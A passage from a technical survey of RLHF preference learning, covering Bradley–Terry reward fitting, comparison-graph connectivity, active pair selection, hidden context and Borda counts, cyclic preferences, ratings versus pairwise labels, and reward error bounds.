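Connected graphs also differ in quality. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a connectivity degree that measures this. For a single prompt with m responses, it equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from how often each pair is compared. If the labels are spread evenly over the chosen pairs, the four-response example gives these values:

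| Pairs compared | Connectivity degree |
|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 0 |
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.78 |
| A–B, A–C, A–D | 1.33 |
| All six pairs | 2.67 |

The chain in the second row scores poorly because the gap between A and D is the sum of three estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate.

Reward estimates can be infinite even when the comparison graph is connected. For example, if A wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as A's reward rises, so no finite value is best. To rule this out, the network of wins and losses must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018, *Modelling rankings in R*). Turner and colleagues' software ensures this by adding artificial comparisons with a hypothetical item, which also pulls the estimates towards equality.

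Preference datasets for language models would fail both tests if every response had its own free reward, because many pairs have only one label and no comparison links different prompts. The reward model's shared parameters connect the data. In a linear model, the feature differences between compared responses need to span every direction that matters for new responses.

The general definition of Pukdee and colleagues covers this case:

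λ_conn = min over f, g of  E[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var(f − g)

f and g are two candidate reward functions, and Δf is the gap f(x, y0) − f(x, y1). The numerator averages over the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g across responses to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts of a chosen test distribution. A small value means that two reward functions exist that nearly agree on the training comparisons but disagree on the test responses, so the labels provide little evidence for choosing between them.

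Pukdee and colleagues combine this with the margin, which is the true reward gap between two responses. The reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself. This leads to a lower bound on accuracy, for any threshold k:

accuracy ≥ P( |true gap| ≥ k ) − C / (k² λ_conn)

where C shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound also requires winners and losers to be independent draws given the prompt.

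In an experiment with 16 artificial items, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. This improved accuracy, especially when there was little data. In another experiment, they made the losing responses extremely bad or extremely good. Connectivity fell sharply in both cases, and accuracy was poor. However, high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and raising it helped only when the margins were already large.

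They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, and its connectivity was much higher. This fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompts. Its estimated connectivity of about 0.0009 is puzzling, because the definition gives 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution. With thousands of features, the minimum may reflect sampling error in the worst direction more than any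 real difference between datasets.

### Letting the learner choose the pairs

In passive data collection, the pairs are fixed before learning starts, while in active collection the learner uses the labels so far to choose which pair to have labelled next. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses both. It also describes an iterative setting between the two, in which prompts are random but responses come from the current policy, so μ changes from round to round.

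Their active rule chooses the prompt and pair about which the data are least informative. With a linear reward and z = φ(x, y0) − φ(x, y1), it picks the largest value of

√( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ),  where H = λI + Σ p_i (1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ

The sum runs over past comparisons, p_i is the estimated preference probability in comparison i, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number. Suppose that responses have two features, length and politeness, and that the responses in each of 100 past pairs differed by 1 in length and were equally polite. With λ = 1 and every p_i equal to one half, the diagonal entries of H are 26 and 1. A new pair that differs only by 1 in length scores 0.20, and one that differs only by 1 in politeness scores 1, so the learner selects the pair that differs in politeness.

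Li, Qian and colleagues prove that the suboptimality after T active comparisons is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Unlike their passive bound, this bound has no term for how well the dataset covers the best policy. The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This expression is 4 for evenly matched responses and about 57 at a reward gap of 4, so the bound is weak if some gaps are very large.

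The guarantee also assumes that the learner can search all prompts and responses for the best question, which nobody can do with text. In the experiment, the learner selected 6,400 labelled pairs from an existing dataset. With the same fitting method, active selection gave a reward model with 70.4% accuracy, against 69.0% for random selection. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the figures were 69.8% and 69.5%. These gains are small and measure how well the model predicts labels, whereas the guarantee is about the policy.

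Other work makes a stronger case for choosing which comparisons to collect. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that sampling prompts uniformly at random can leave a constant suboptimality gap, while its active method shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports matching or beating earlier methods with one sixth of the data and a single comparison per prompt.

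*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends collecting labels for near-ties. This is compatible with the finding that large margins help, because that finding concerns which pairs a fitted model will order correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label contributes p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the information about the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, but the feature difference z is close to zero if the two responses are nearly identical. The most useful pairs therefore have similar rewards and very different features.

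When pairs are chosen actively, the samples are no longer independent. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the contexts independent but lets each pair depend on all earlier labels, which requires different proof techniques. Each new label is still independent of the past once the prompt and pair are known, so the Bradley–Terry loss remains usable, but error bars that assume independent samples may not be. Developers also need a separate, randomly drawn test set, because accuracy on pairs picked for their difficulty is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary pairs.

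### A checklist for the sampling assumption

1. Does the same ρ generate the data and define suboptimality? If it does, compare the dataset's prompts with those that users will send.
2. Does the proof take the pairs as given, or does it need a particular μ? A result for pairs from the initial model does not cover a dataset of other models' responses.
3. What does n count? It may be prompts, rankings or pairs, and with nine responses per prompt the number of pairs is 36 times the number of prompts.
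4. If the pairs come from rankings, did labellers rank every response? With partial rankings, look for an argument that the chosen pairs give a consistent estimate.
5. What links responses that nobody compared directly? It should be a chain of comparisons or a stated assumption about shared features.
6. Did earlier labels influence later pairs? If they did, a theorem for independent samples does not apply.
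7. Which pairs make up the test set, and do they resemble the choices that the trained policy will face?

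## Stating how preference labels arise and what the fit recovers

Most theorems about reward modelling begin with a true reward and derive the labels from it. Pukdee and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They begin with the data, a distribution D(x, y_w, y_l) over prompts, winners and losers, and ask which reward, if any, could account for it. For every pair of responses that labellers compare, D fixes a preference probability:

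P(y0 beats y1 | x) = D(x, y0, y1) / [ D(x, y0, y1) + D(x, y1, y0) ]

If A beats B in 30% of a prompt's comparisons and B beats A in 10%, the preference probability for A over B is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, regardless of the other 60%. This definition assumes nothing about how people judge. The probability also doesn't depend on how often the pair is sampled, because ρ and μ, which determine that frequency, cancel from the ratio.

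### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these probabilities exactly when there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair,

D(x, y0, y1) / D(x, y1, y0) = h(x, y0) / h(x, y1)

The reward is then log h. The left side is the odds that y0 beats y1, so the condition requires A's odds against C to equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C.

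Suppose three responses have P(A beats B) = P(B beats C) = 0.9 and P(A beats C) = 0.6, which gives odds of 9, 9 and 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C would have to be 9 × 9 = 81, a probability of about 0.99, so no reward function fits all three probabilities. The majority preferences are still transitive, with A ahead of B and both ahead of C. Labellers may be attending to different qualities in different pairs.

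The Bradley–Terry condition is restrictive when a prompt has many responses. With ten responses, a reward has only nine independent differences to match 45 preference probabilities. But the condition can fail only where the comparisons form a loop. Many preference datasets contain a single pair per prompt, so some reward can match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. Such data cannot be used to reject the Bradley–Terry model unless the reward model's shared features link the rewards for different prompts.

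One way of producing data guarantees the condition. Suppose that, given the prompt, the winner and the loser are independent draws, the winner from a distribution p+(y | x) and the loser from p−(y | x). Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward then exists, and that up to the usual constant for each prompt it is

r(x, y) = log( p+(y | x) / p−(y | x) )

Under independence, the odds for y0 over y1 are p+(y0 | x) p−(y1 | x) / [ p+(y1 | x) p−(y0 | x) ], which has the required form with h = p+/p−. For example, suppose the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios h are 3, 1 and 0.2, so the odds are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 15 for A over C, which is the product of the first two, as required.

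Independence describes data in which one generator supplies the good responses and another supplies the bad ones. The reward then measures how much more often the first generator produces a response than the second does, which may have little to do with quality. If the first generator opens half its responses with a greeting, the second opens 5% with one, and greetings are unrelated to the rest of the text, then adding a greeting raises the reward by log 19 ≈ 2.9.

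In ordinary labelled data, the winner and loser are usually not independent, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If two responses come from one policy and a labeller picks the winner, the chance of each outcome depends on both rewards, so knowing the winner gives information about the loser. The converse theorem allows for this: whenever a Bradley–Terry reward exists, some independent distribution has the same preference probabilities, but it need not be the one that produced the data. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a sign of possible trouble, for instance when each winner is an edited version of its loser. Such dependence is a reason to check the model but does not by itself rule it out.

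### Choosing a link function

Other models replace the logistic function with a different link function F, which turns the reward gap into a preference probability:

P(y0 beats y1 | x) = F( r(x, y0) − r(x, y1) )

F must be increasing and satisfy F(z) + F(−z) = 1, so that the probabilities are consistent whichever response is listed first. We can derive such a function by assuming that the labeller forms a noisy impression of each response and picks the one that seems better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds its reward model on this idea and proves that Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the impressions follow Gumbel distributions (skewed bell curves) of a fixed shape. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

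The two links differ mainly on lopsided pairs. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A in 12 comparisons out of 1,000, and Thurstone–Mosteller predicts 5. Neither can fit the example above, in which C wins 400 times. No other link function can fit it either, because the gap between A and C is the sum of two positive gaps, so A must beat C at least as often as it beats B.

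Assuming the wrong link function does less harm than assuming a reward when none exists. Suppose that everyone shares one true reward, the reward model can give every response its own score, and the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. A Bradley–Terry fit then orders the responses correctly in the limit of infinite data, whatever the true link. But if the true link is not logistic, the fit gets the sizes of the reward differences wrong, which changes the KL-penalised policy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that the resulting loss of performance may not be negligible, and develops a method that does not require a known link.

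### What the fit recovers when no reward fits

The Bradley–Terry loss still has a minimum when no reward matches the labels. Consider one pair with true preference probability p and predicted probability q. The average loss on it is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which equals the entropy of the label plus the KL divergence

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The entropy does not depend on the reward, and the divergence is zero only when q = p. Adding up the pairs gives the decomposition that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

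L(r) = constant + Σ w(x, y0, y1) KL( P(y0 beats y1 | x), σ(r(x, y0) − r(x, y1)) )

The sum runs over unordered pairs, and w is the share of comparisons that each pair receives. Fitting is therefore a KL projection onto the Bradley–Terry model. It selects the preference probabilities closest to the true ones among those a Bradley–Terry reward could produce, giving more weight to frequently compared pairs.

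In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the weights strongly affect the fitted reward gaps. At the minimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, A wins on average 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 of every two comparisons. By symmetry, A and B are separated by the same gap d as B and C, so σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.5, and d is about 0.76. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, both gaps are log 9 = 2.20.

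| Pairs compared | r_A − r_B | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preference probabilities | none exists | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A–B and B–C only | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| All three equally | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 90% A–C, 5% each for the others | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The fit in the second row is perfect on every compared pair, but its prediction for A over C is wrong by 39 percentage points. A held-out test set drawn in the same way would not reveal this error. When all three pairs are compared equally often, every prediction is wrong, even with more labels.

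The order of the responses is the same in each case, but the policies differ. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response probability one third, the KL-penalised optimal policy produces A 89% of the time under the second row's rewards and 59% under the third row's. So μ changes the final policy here, whereas it would affect only the speed of convergence if the Bradley–Terry model held and the comparisons linked all the responses.

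Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection in a simulation. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preference probabilities so that no reward could match them, without changing the projection. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards approached the same target in both settings. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original probabilities, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones.

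The projection depends on the loss function. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) first estimates each preference probability and then finds the scores whose gaps are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds. In the three-response example, this gives a gap of 0.87 between A and B instead of 0.76. The result does not depend on how often each pair appears, but every pair needs an estimate. Near-certain preferences also strongly influence the scores because their log-odds are large.

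The two summaries can even give opposite answers about which kind of response people favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four responses in two groups, where one response in the first group beats one in the second 98% of the time. The average log-odds between the groups favour the first group, but its average fitted Bradley–Terry reward is lower. A win rate of 98% contributes log-odds of 3.9, but in the balance of wins it counts as only 0.48 above an even split. A bias measured from raw log-odds may therefore have the opposite sign in the reward model.

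### Labels that depend on hidden context

Preference probabilities often violate the Bradley–Terry condition because the labels depend on something that is not in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It can be the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing error of judgement. The earlier example, in which half the users wanted toxic text and half did not, is a case of hidden context with only two responses.

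With more responses, hidden context also affects the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally likely, the fitted rewards put the responses in order of their Borda count, the average probability of beating a randomly chosen response. The balance of wins explains why. For every response y, the fit satisfies

average over y′ of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′ | x)

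where a response counts as beating itself half the time. The right side is the Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(x, y) for every response, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward.

Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, so including it is better than leaving it out. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for including it is lower by log 4 ≈ 1.39.

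The Borda count ignores how much a person gains from a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the response's average percentile, which is the share of responses it beats in each hidden context, averaged over contexts. A response that saves someone's career and one that is slightly better than the rest both reach the top percentile. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme views, but also that of people with a great deal at stake.

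The ordering matches the average utility when hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. Occasional slips by labellers may meet this condition, but disagreement about values generally does not, because it affects some responses far more than others.

#### What majorities want, and how labellers could respond

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count, a voting rule, can fail to rank first a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60% of the votes, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, so its Borda count is 0.7. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.3 higher than A. Whether this is a mistake depends on what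 the developer wants, since 40% of labellers rank A last and none rank B last.

The rule also rewards strategic labelling, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% who favour A pretend that B is their last choice, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins. A formal setting that treats labels as honest reports of preference has to assume that labellers do not know or do not care how developers will use the labels.

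#### Why the sampling matters even more

When preferences depend on hidden context, the way developers sample responses can determine which one ranks highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to pairs of responses drawn independently from any distribution. The Borda count then averages over that distribution, so common alternatives have more weight.

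They give an example with two equally large groups. The first group assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. If the first two responses are equally common and the third makes up 2% of the draws, the fit ranks the second response above the first. Raising the third response's share to 4% reverses that order. Even infinite data would not correct this, because changing the response shares changes the rewards the fit converges to.

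When labellers have different rewards, the fitted ranking also depends on the link function. If all three responses are equally common, halving the reward gaps inside the logistic function for every labeller reverses the order of the first two, even though the average rewards stay the same. A wrong link doesn't affect the ranking when all labellers share one reward.

Another of their examples shows how a fit can favour responses that only a minority of people want most. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones, yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative and receive the highest fitted reward.

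#### What would recover the average reward

Anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average reward, however many there are. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. Everyone might have a reward gap of 0.41 in A's favour, or 80% of people might have a gap of 1.10 in A's favour and the rest a gap of 10 in B's favour. Both populations choose A at the same rate, but the average gap is 0.41 in the first and −1.12 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this impossibility for error-free labellers, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous preference model.

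Developers therefore need different data or a different aim. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second label from the same person allows an approximate correction for disagreement. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context instead. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which becomes wide where labels conflict. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, half of which has labels for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which half a pair came from. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards:

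| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using a low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its distribution, since learning a distribution did not reduce the problem by itself. This method penalises responses that receive both favourable and unfavourable labels. That is a choice about how to treat disagreement, and it would also penalise a harmless response that divides opinion.

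### When scores become outcome probabilities

The Borda result determines the order of the fitted rewards but not their values. The values matter if somebody reads them as probabilities, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They studied a language model that predicts what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past a protected object. The model assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes, nine of which count as hazards. For each layout and push, they found the true probabilities by simulating 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

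The judge sees the outcome of one simulated run and truthfully picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to it. The run's outcome is the hidden context, because it is shown to the judge but not to the model. Bradley–Terry training then treats each candidate's log-probability as its reward.

A smaller example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose the cube ends up on the left or the right with equal probability, and never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "left" wins if the cube went left, and "middle" wins if it went right, because the middle is closer to the right than the left is. So "middle" beats "left" half the time, and by the same reasoning it beats "right" half the time. All three outcomes are evenly matched, so Bradley–Terry training gives each a probability of one third, although the cube never ends up in the middle.

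Shi and colleagues started from a model whose hazard probabilities on unseen layouts were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. In the main experiment, they trained it on 64 comparisons for each combination of layout and push. The average probability it assigned to outcomes absent from all 80 simulations rose from 0.8% to 39.0% in one run and 43.1% in another. Before training, they had calculated that the loss would be lowest when this average was 37.9%. The shift persisted with 1,024 comparisons per combination.

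The comparisons contained enough information to avoid this error. A second training objective used the same labels but included the judge's rule to calculate how likely each label was under the model's predicted outcomes. It left only 0.5% and 0.6% on the absent outcomes. Since the model, data and starting point were identical, this is strong evidence that the error came from a false assumption about how the labels arose.

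How much the misplaced probability reduced utility depended on which outcomes received it. Some were physically impossible hazards, such as a cube that falls below the table while remaining on it. Assigning probability to these hazards made safe pushes look dangerous. With a fixed safety threshold, utility per decision was 3.2 percentage points lower than with the objective that was given the judge's rule. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss but required the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the impossible outcomes were excluded, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but the average utility loss fell below 1 point.

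The study used one small language model, one simulated task and one judge, so its numbers cannot be applied to ordinary reward models. Its lesson for a formal setting is that the question put to the labeller matters. "Which outcome is closer to what happened?" and "Which outcome is more likely?" can have different answers, and the Bradley–Terry loss assumes that the labeller compares outcomes by the score being fitted.

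### Cyclic preferences

Hidden context can also produce cycles, as in the earlier example of three equal groups, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts a probability of one half for every pair. Its accuracy on the labels is 50%, whereas a model that fitted each pair separately would reach 67%.

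Uneven sampling breaks the tie between the fitted rewards. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward gap in each pair is log 2, and the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Even with balanced sampling, small errors in the fitted rewards decide which response a greedy policy chooses.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, respond by dropping the reward and learning a preference function, which takes two responses and returns the probability that the first wins. They seek the von Neumann winner, the policy introduced earlier, which they call a minimax winner. If a reward explains the preferences, this policy is also the best policy for that reward.

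Earlier methods usually found such a policy by training two policies against each other, which can be unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one is enough, because the game looks the same to both players. They state the method for trajectories, but for a single prompt it amounts to the following steps:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
2. Use the preference function to compare each response with the others.
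3. Give each response a reward equal to its share of wins.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

The share of wins is a Borda count relative to the current policy, so it changes as the policy changes. Suppose the policy outputs A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C, which beats A, then has the highest expected share of wins (0.54), and training shifts probability towards it. A fixed reward model could not adjust in this way. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy over T rounds approaches the minimax winner, with an error of at most 2Reg(T)/T, where Reg(T) is the learning algorithm's total regret and grows more slowly than T.

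Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, where it handled cyclic preferences that a reward model could not. How much this matters for language models depends on how common cycles are in language-model preference data. As evidence for cycles, they cite psychological research on individuals and groups, and high disagreement between annotators of language-model data. Disagreement makes cycles possible but does not show that they are frequent. A method without a reward model also needs a judge for every new comparison during training, so developers have reason to measure how common cycles are before adopting one.

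Preferences can form a cycle even if each response has a sensible distribution of scores. For example, suppose ratings vary between labellers, so that A receives 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B receives 1, 6 or 8, and C receives 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but with independent draws, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A Bradley–Terry model with a single score per response cannot represent this cycle. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* can, because it learns a probability for each rating and calculates the chance that one response's rating exceeds the other's.

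### Ratings compared with pairwise labels

The example also shows that an average rating depends on how much better a response is, whereas a comparison records only which response wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward to numerical utilities by least squares recovers their average over hidden contexts, which fitting to comparisons cannot do. This result favours ratings only if people can report their utilities on a common scale.

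In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) model the average rating as an increasing but distorted function of the true reward. Because the distortion preserves the order of the responses, infinite data would still identify the best one.

With finite data, it can slow learning considerably. If the average rating is the square of the true reward, true rewards of 0.1 and 0 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0, which are much harder to tell apart if the noise stays the same size. Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case suboptimality then falls no faster than 1/n^(1/4), even when the data cover every response equally. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model under the true reward give a rate of 1/√n. Reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data at the first rate and 100 times as much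 at the second.

They then show that this advantage comes from assuming that ratings are distorted but comparisons are not. When they apply the same distortion to comparisons, people choose between responses according to the distorted reward. For one prompt with two responses and distorted rewards between 0 and 1, learning the better response then takes fewer ratings than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise is at most 4. That variance is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so learning from ratings takes fewer labels at most plausible noise levels.

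Ji and colleagues conclude from the practical success of comparisons that people probably judge pairs with less bias. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because methods based on comparisons could succeed for other reasons. The theorem assumes that the labels are unbiased, so anyone who cites it as proof that comparisons are better has to defend that assumption separately.

Developers who already have ratings must decide whether to fit the ratings themselves or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in the one-step setting. It writes the true reward as f(x, y) + b(x), where the reward model can represent f but perhaps not b. The prompt-specific term b(x) might come from a rater who was harsh on every response to one prompt. This term cancels from the difference between two ratings for the same prompt, but it distorts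 a model that fits each rating separately.

Taking differences also discards information. Suppose the reward is θ(1 + a), where θ is unknown and a is 1 for a rare kind of response and 0 otherwise. Every rating helps to estimate θ, but the difference between two ratings for the same prompt helps only if exactly one response is of the rare kind. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for linear reward models. Differences remove the bias due to b(x) but can increase the variance of the estimates.

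They tested both on 1,000 prompts with up to 512 scored responses each, training on 800 prompts and choosing responses for the other 200. With at least 64 responses per prompt, fitting differences gave policies with lower suboptimality for all three sources of scores. At 512 responses, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The scores came from existing reward models, not people. Such scores may contain the arbitrary prompt-specific constants described earlier, which differences remove, so the gain may be smaller with human ratings. The analysis also uses squared errors on numerical differences, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss.

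Developers can also train on both comparisons and ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives one theoretical reason. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the error in a predicted preference probability is at most a quarter of the error in the reward gap. If each of two scores is within 0.2 of the truth, the predicted probability is within 0.1. Accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate scores, because two scores that are both 5 points too high still predict the comparison perfectly. Ratings can supply the overall level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined, provided that raters mean the same thing by a given score on different prompts.

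## Bounding the reward error and checking coverage of the trained policy

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model can represent the true reward, the fitted reward will be wrong because the dataset is finite and the labels are random. Theorists usually first bound the error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs, then work out how large the error can be on the responses that the trained policy prefers.

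### The error on the compared pairs

Zhu and colleagues take the first step for a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). They assume that no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector longer than B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. Let z_i = φ(x_i, y0_i) − φ(x_i, y1_i) be the difference in features between the two responses of comparison i. The covariance of these differences is

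S = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ

and its diagonal entries show how much the compared responses differ in each feature. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(S+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),  where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

Here ‖u‖_M means √(uᵀMu), d is the number of features and C is a universal constant. λ is a small positive number that keeps the expression well behaved when there is some direction in which no pair varies. If there is no such direction, λ can be 0.

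With λ = 0, the left side has a simple meaning:

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_S = √( (1/n) Σ [ (θ̂ − θ⋆) · z_i ]² )

This is the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness can be completely wrong without affecting this error.

The proof has three steps, which explain where d and γ come from.

1. The loss curves upwards around the true weights. Its second derivative in a direction u is the average of p_i(1 − p_i)(u · z_i)², where p_i is the preference probability. If γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), the curvature is at least γ times the mean squared change in the gaps.
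2. At the true weights, the slope of the loss is pure label noise. Noise can push the estimate in d directions, and its total size is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).
3. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true weights do. Curvature times the squared error is therefore at most noise times error, so the error is at most noise divided by γ.

The constant γ can affect the bound more than n does. It equals 0.197 when LB = 1 and 0.0066 when LB = 5. Because the bound contains γ²n, moving LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same statistical error by about 870. However, the lemma has LB in the exponents of γ where the proof uses 2LB, since two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. With that correction, the factor is about 5.3 million rather than 870.

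Both factors exaggerate how hard the problem is. When one response nearly always wins, the curvature is small, but so is the label noise, since the variance of a label is also p(1 − p). The proof assumes the noise is always at its largest. Standard large-sample theory gives a squared error of at most about d/(γn), with γ instead of γ², which reduces the factors to about 30 and 2,300. The bound of Li, Qian and colleagues for active comparisons has this milder dependence. It is still worth looking for such a constant when a paper summarises its result as "of order √(d/n)", as the informal version of Zhu and colleagues' lemma does.

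The linear assumption is harder to relax. Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but their bound contains a term that depends on the reward's second derivatives and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term. The lemma therefore does not guarantee developers who train the whole network that more comparisons will bring the error to zero.

### From reward gaps to the policy

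To get from the reward to the greedy policy π̂, add and subtract the fitted reward r̂ in the definition of suboptimality:

SubOpt(π̂) = E[ r⋆(x, π⋆(x)) − r̂(x, π⋆(x)) ] + E[ r̂(x, π⋆(x)) − r̂(x, π̂(x)) ] + E[ r̂(x, π̂(x)) − r⋆(x, π̂(x)) ]

The first term is how much the reward model underrates the best response. The second is never positive, because π̂ picks the response with the highest fitted reward. The third is how much the model overrates the response that π̂ picks.

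The third term is the main risk, because π̂ picks responses whose fitted reward is high. If 100 responses are equally good and their fitted rewards have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the response with the highest fitted reward is overrated by 2.5 on average. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a spurious correlation between the policy and the reward, which come from the same data.

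Coverage determines how large these errors can be. For any difference in features u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|(θ̂ − θ⋆) · u| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_S × ‖u‖_(S⁻¹)

The lemma bounds the first factor. The second factor is large when the compared pairs rarely differ in the direction u, and it is closely related to the score that the active rule of Li, Qian and colleagues uses to pick pairs. If 99% of pairs differ only by one unit of length and 1% differ only by one unit of politeness, the second factor is 1.01 for a response one unit longer than a reference response and 10 for a response one unit more polite. The more polite response therefore needs about 100 times as much data for the same guarantee.

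The comparison with a reference matters. Zhu and colleagues write the coverage term for the best policy as

‖ E[φ(x, π⋆(x))] − v ‖_((S+λI)⁻¹),  with x drawn from ρ

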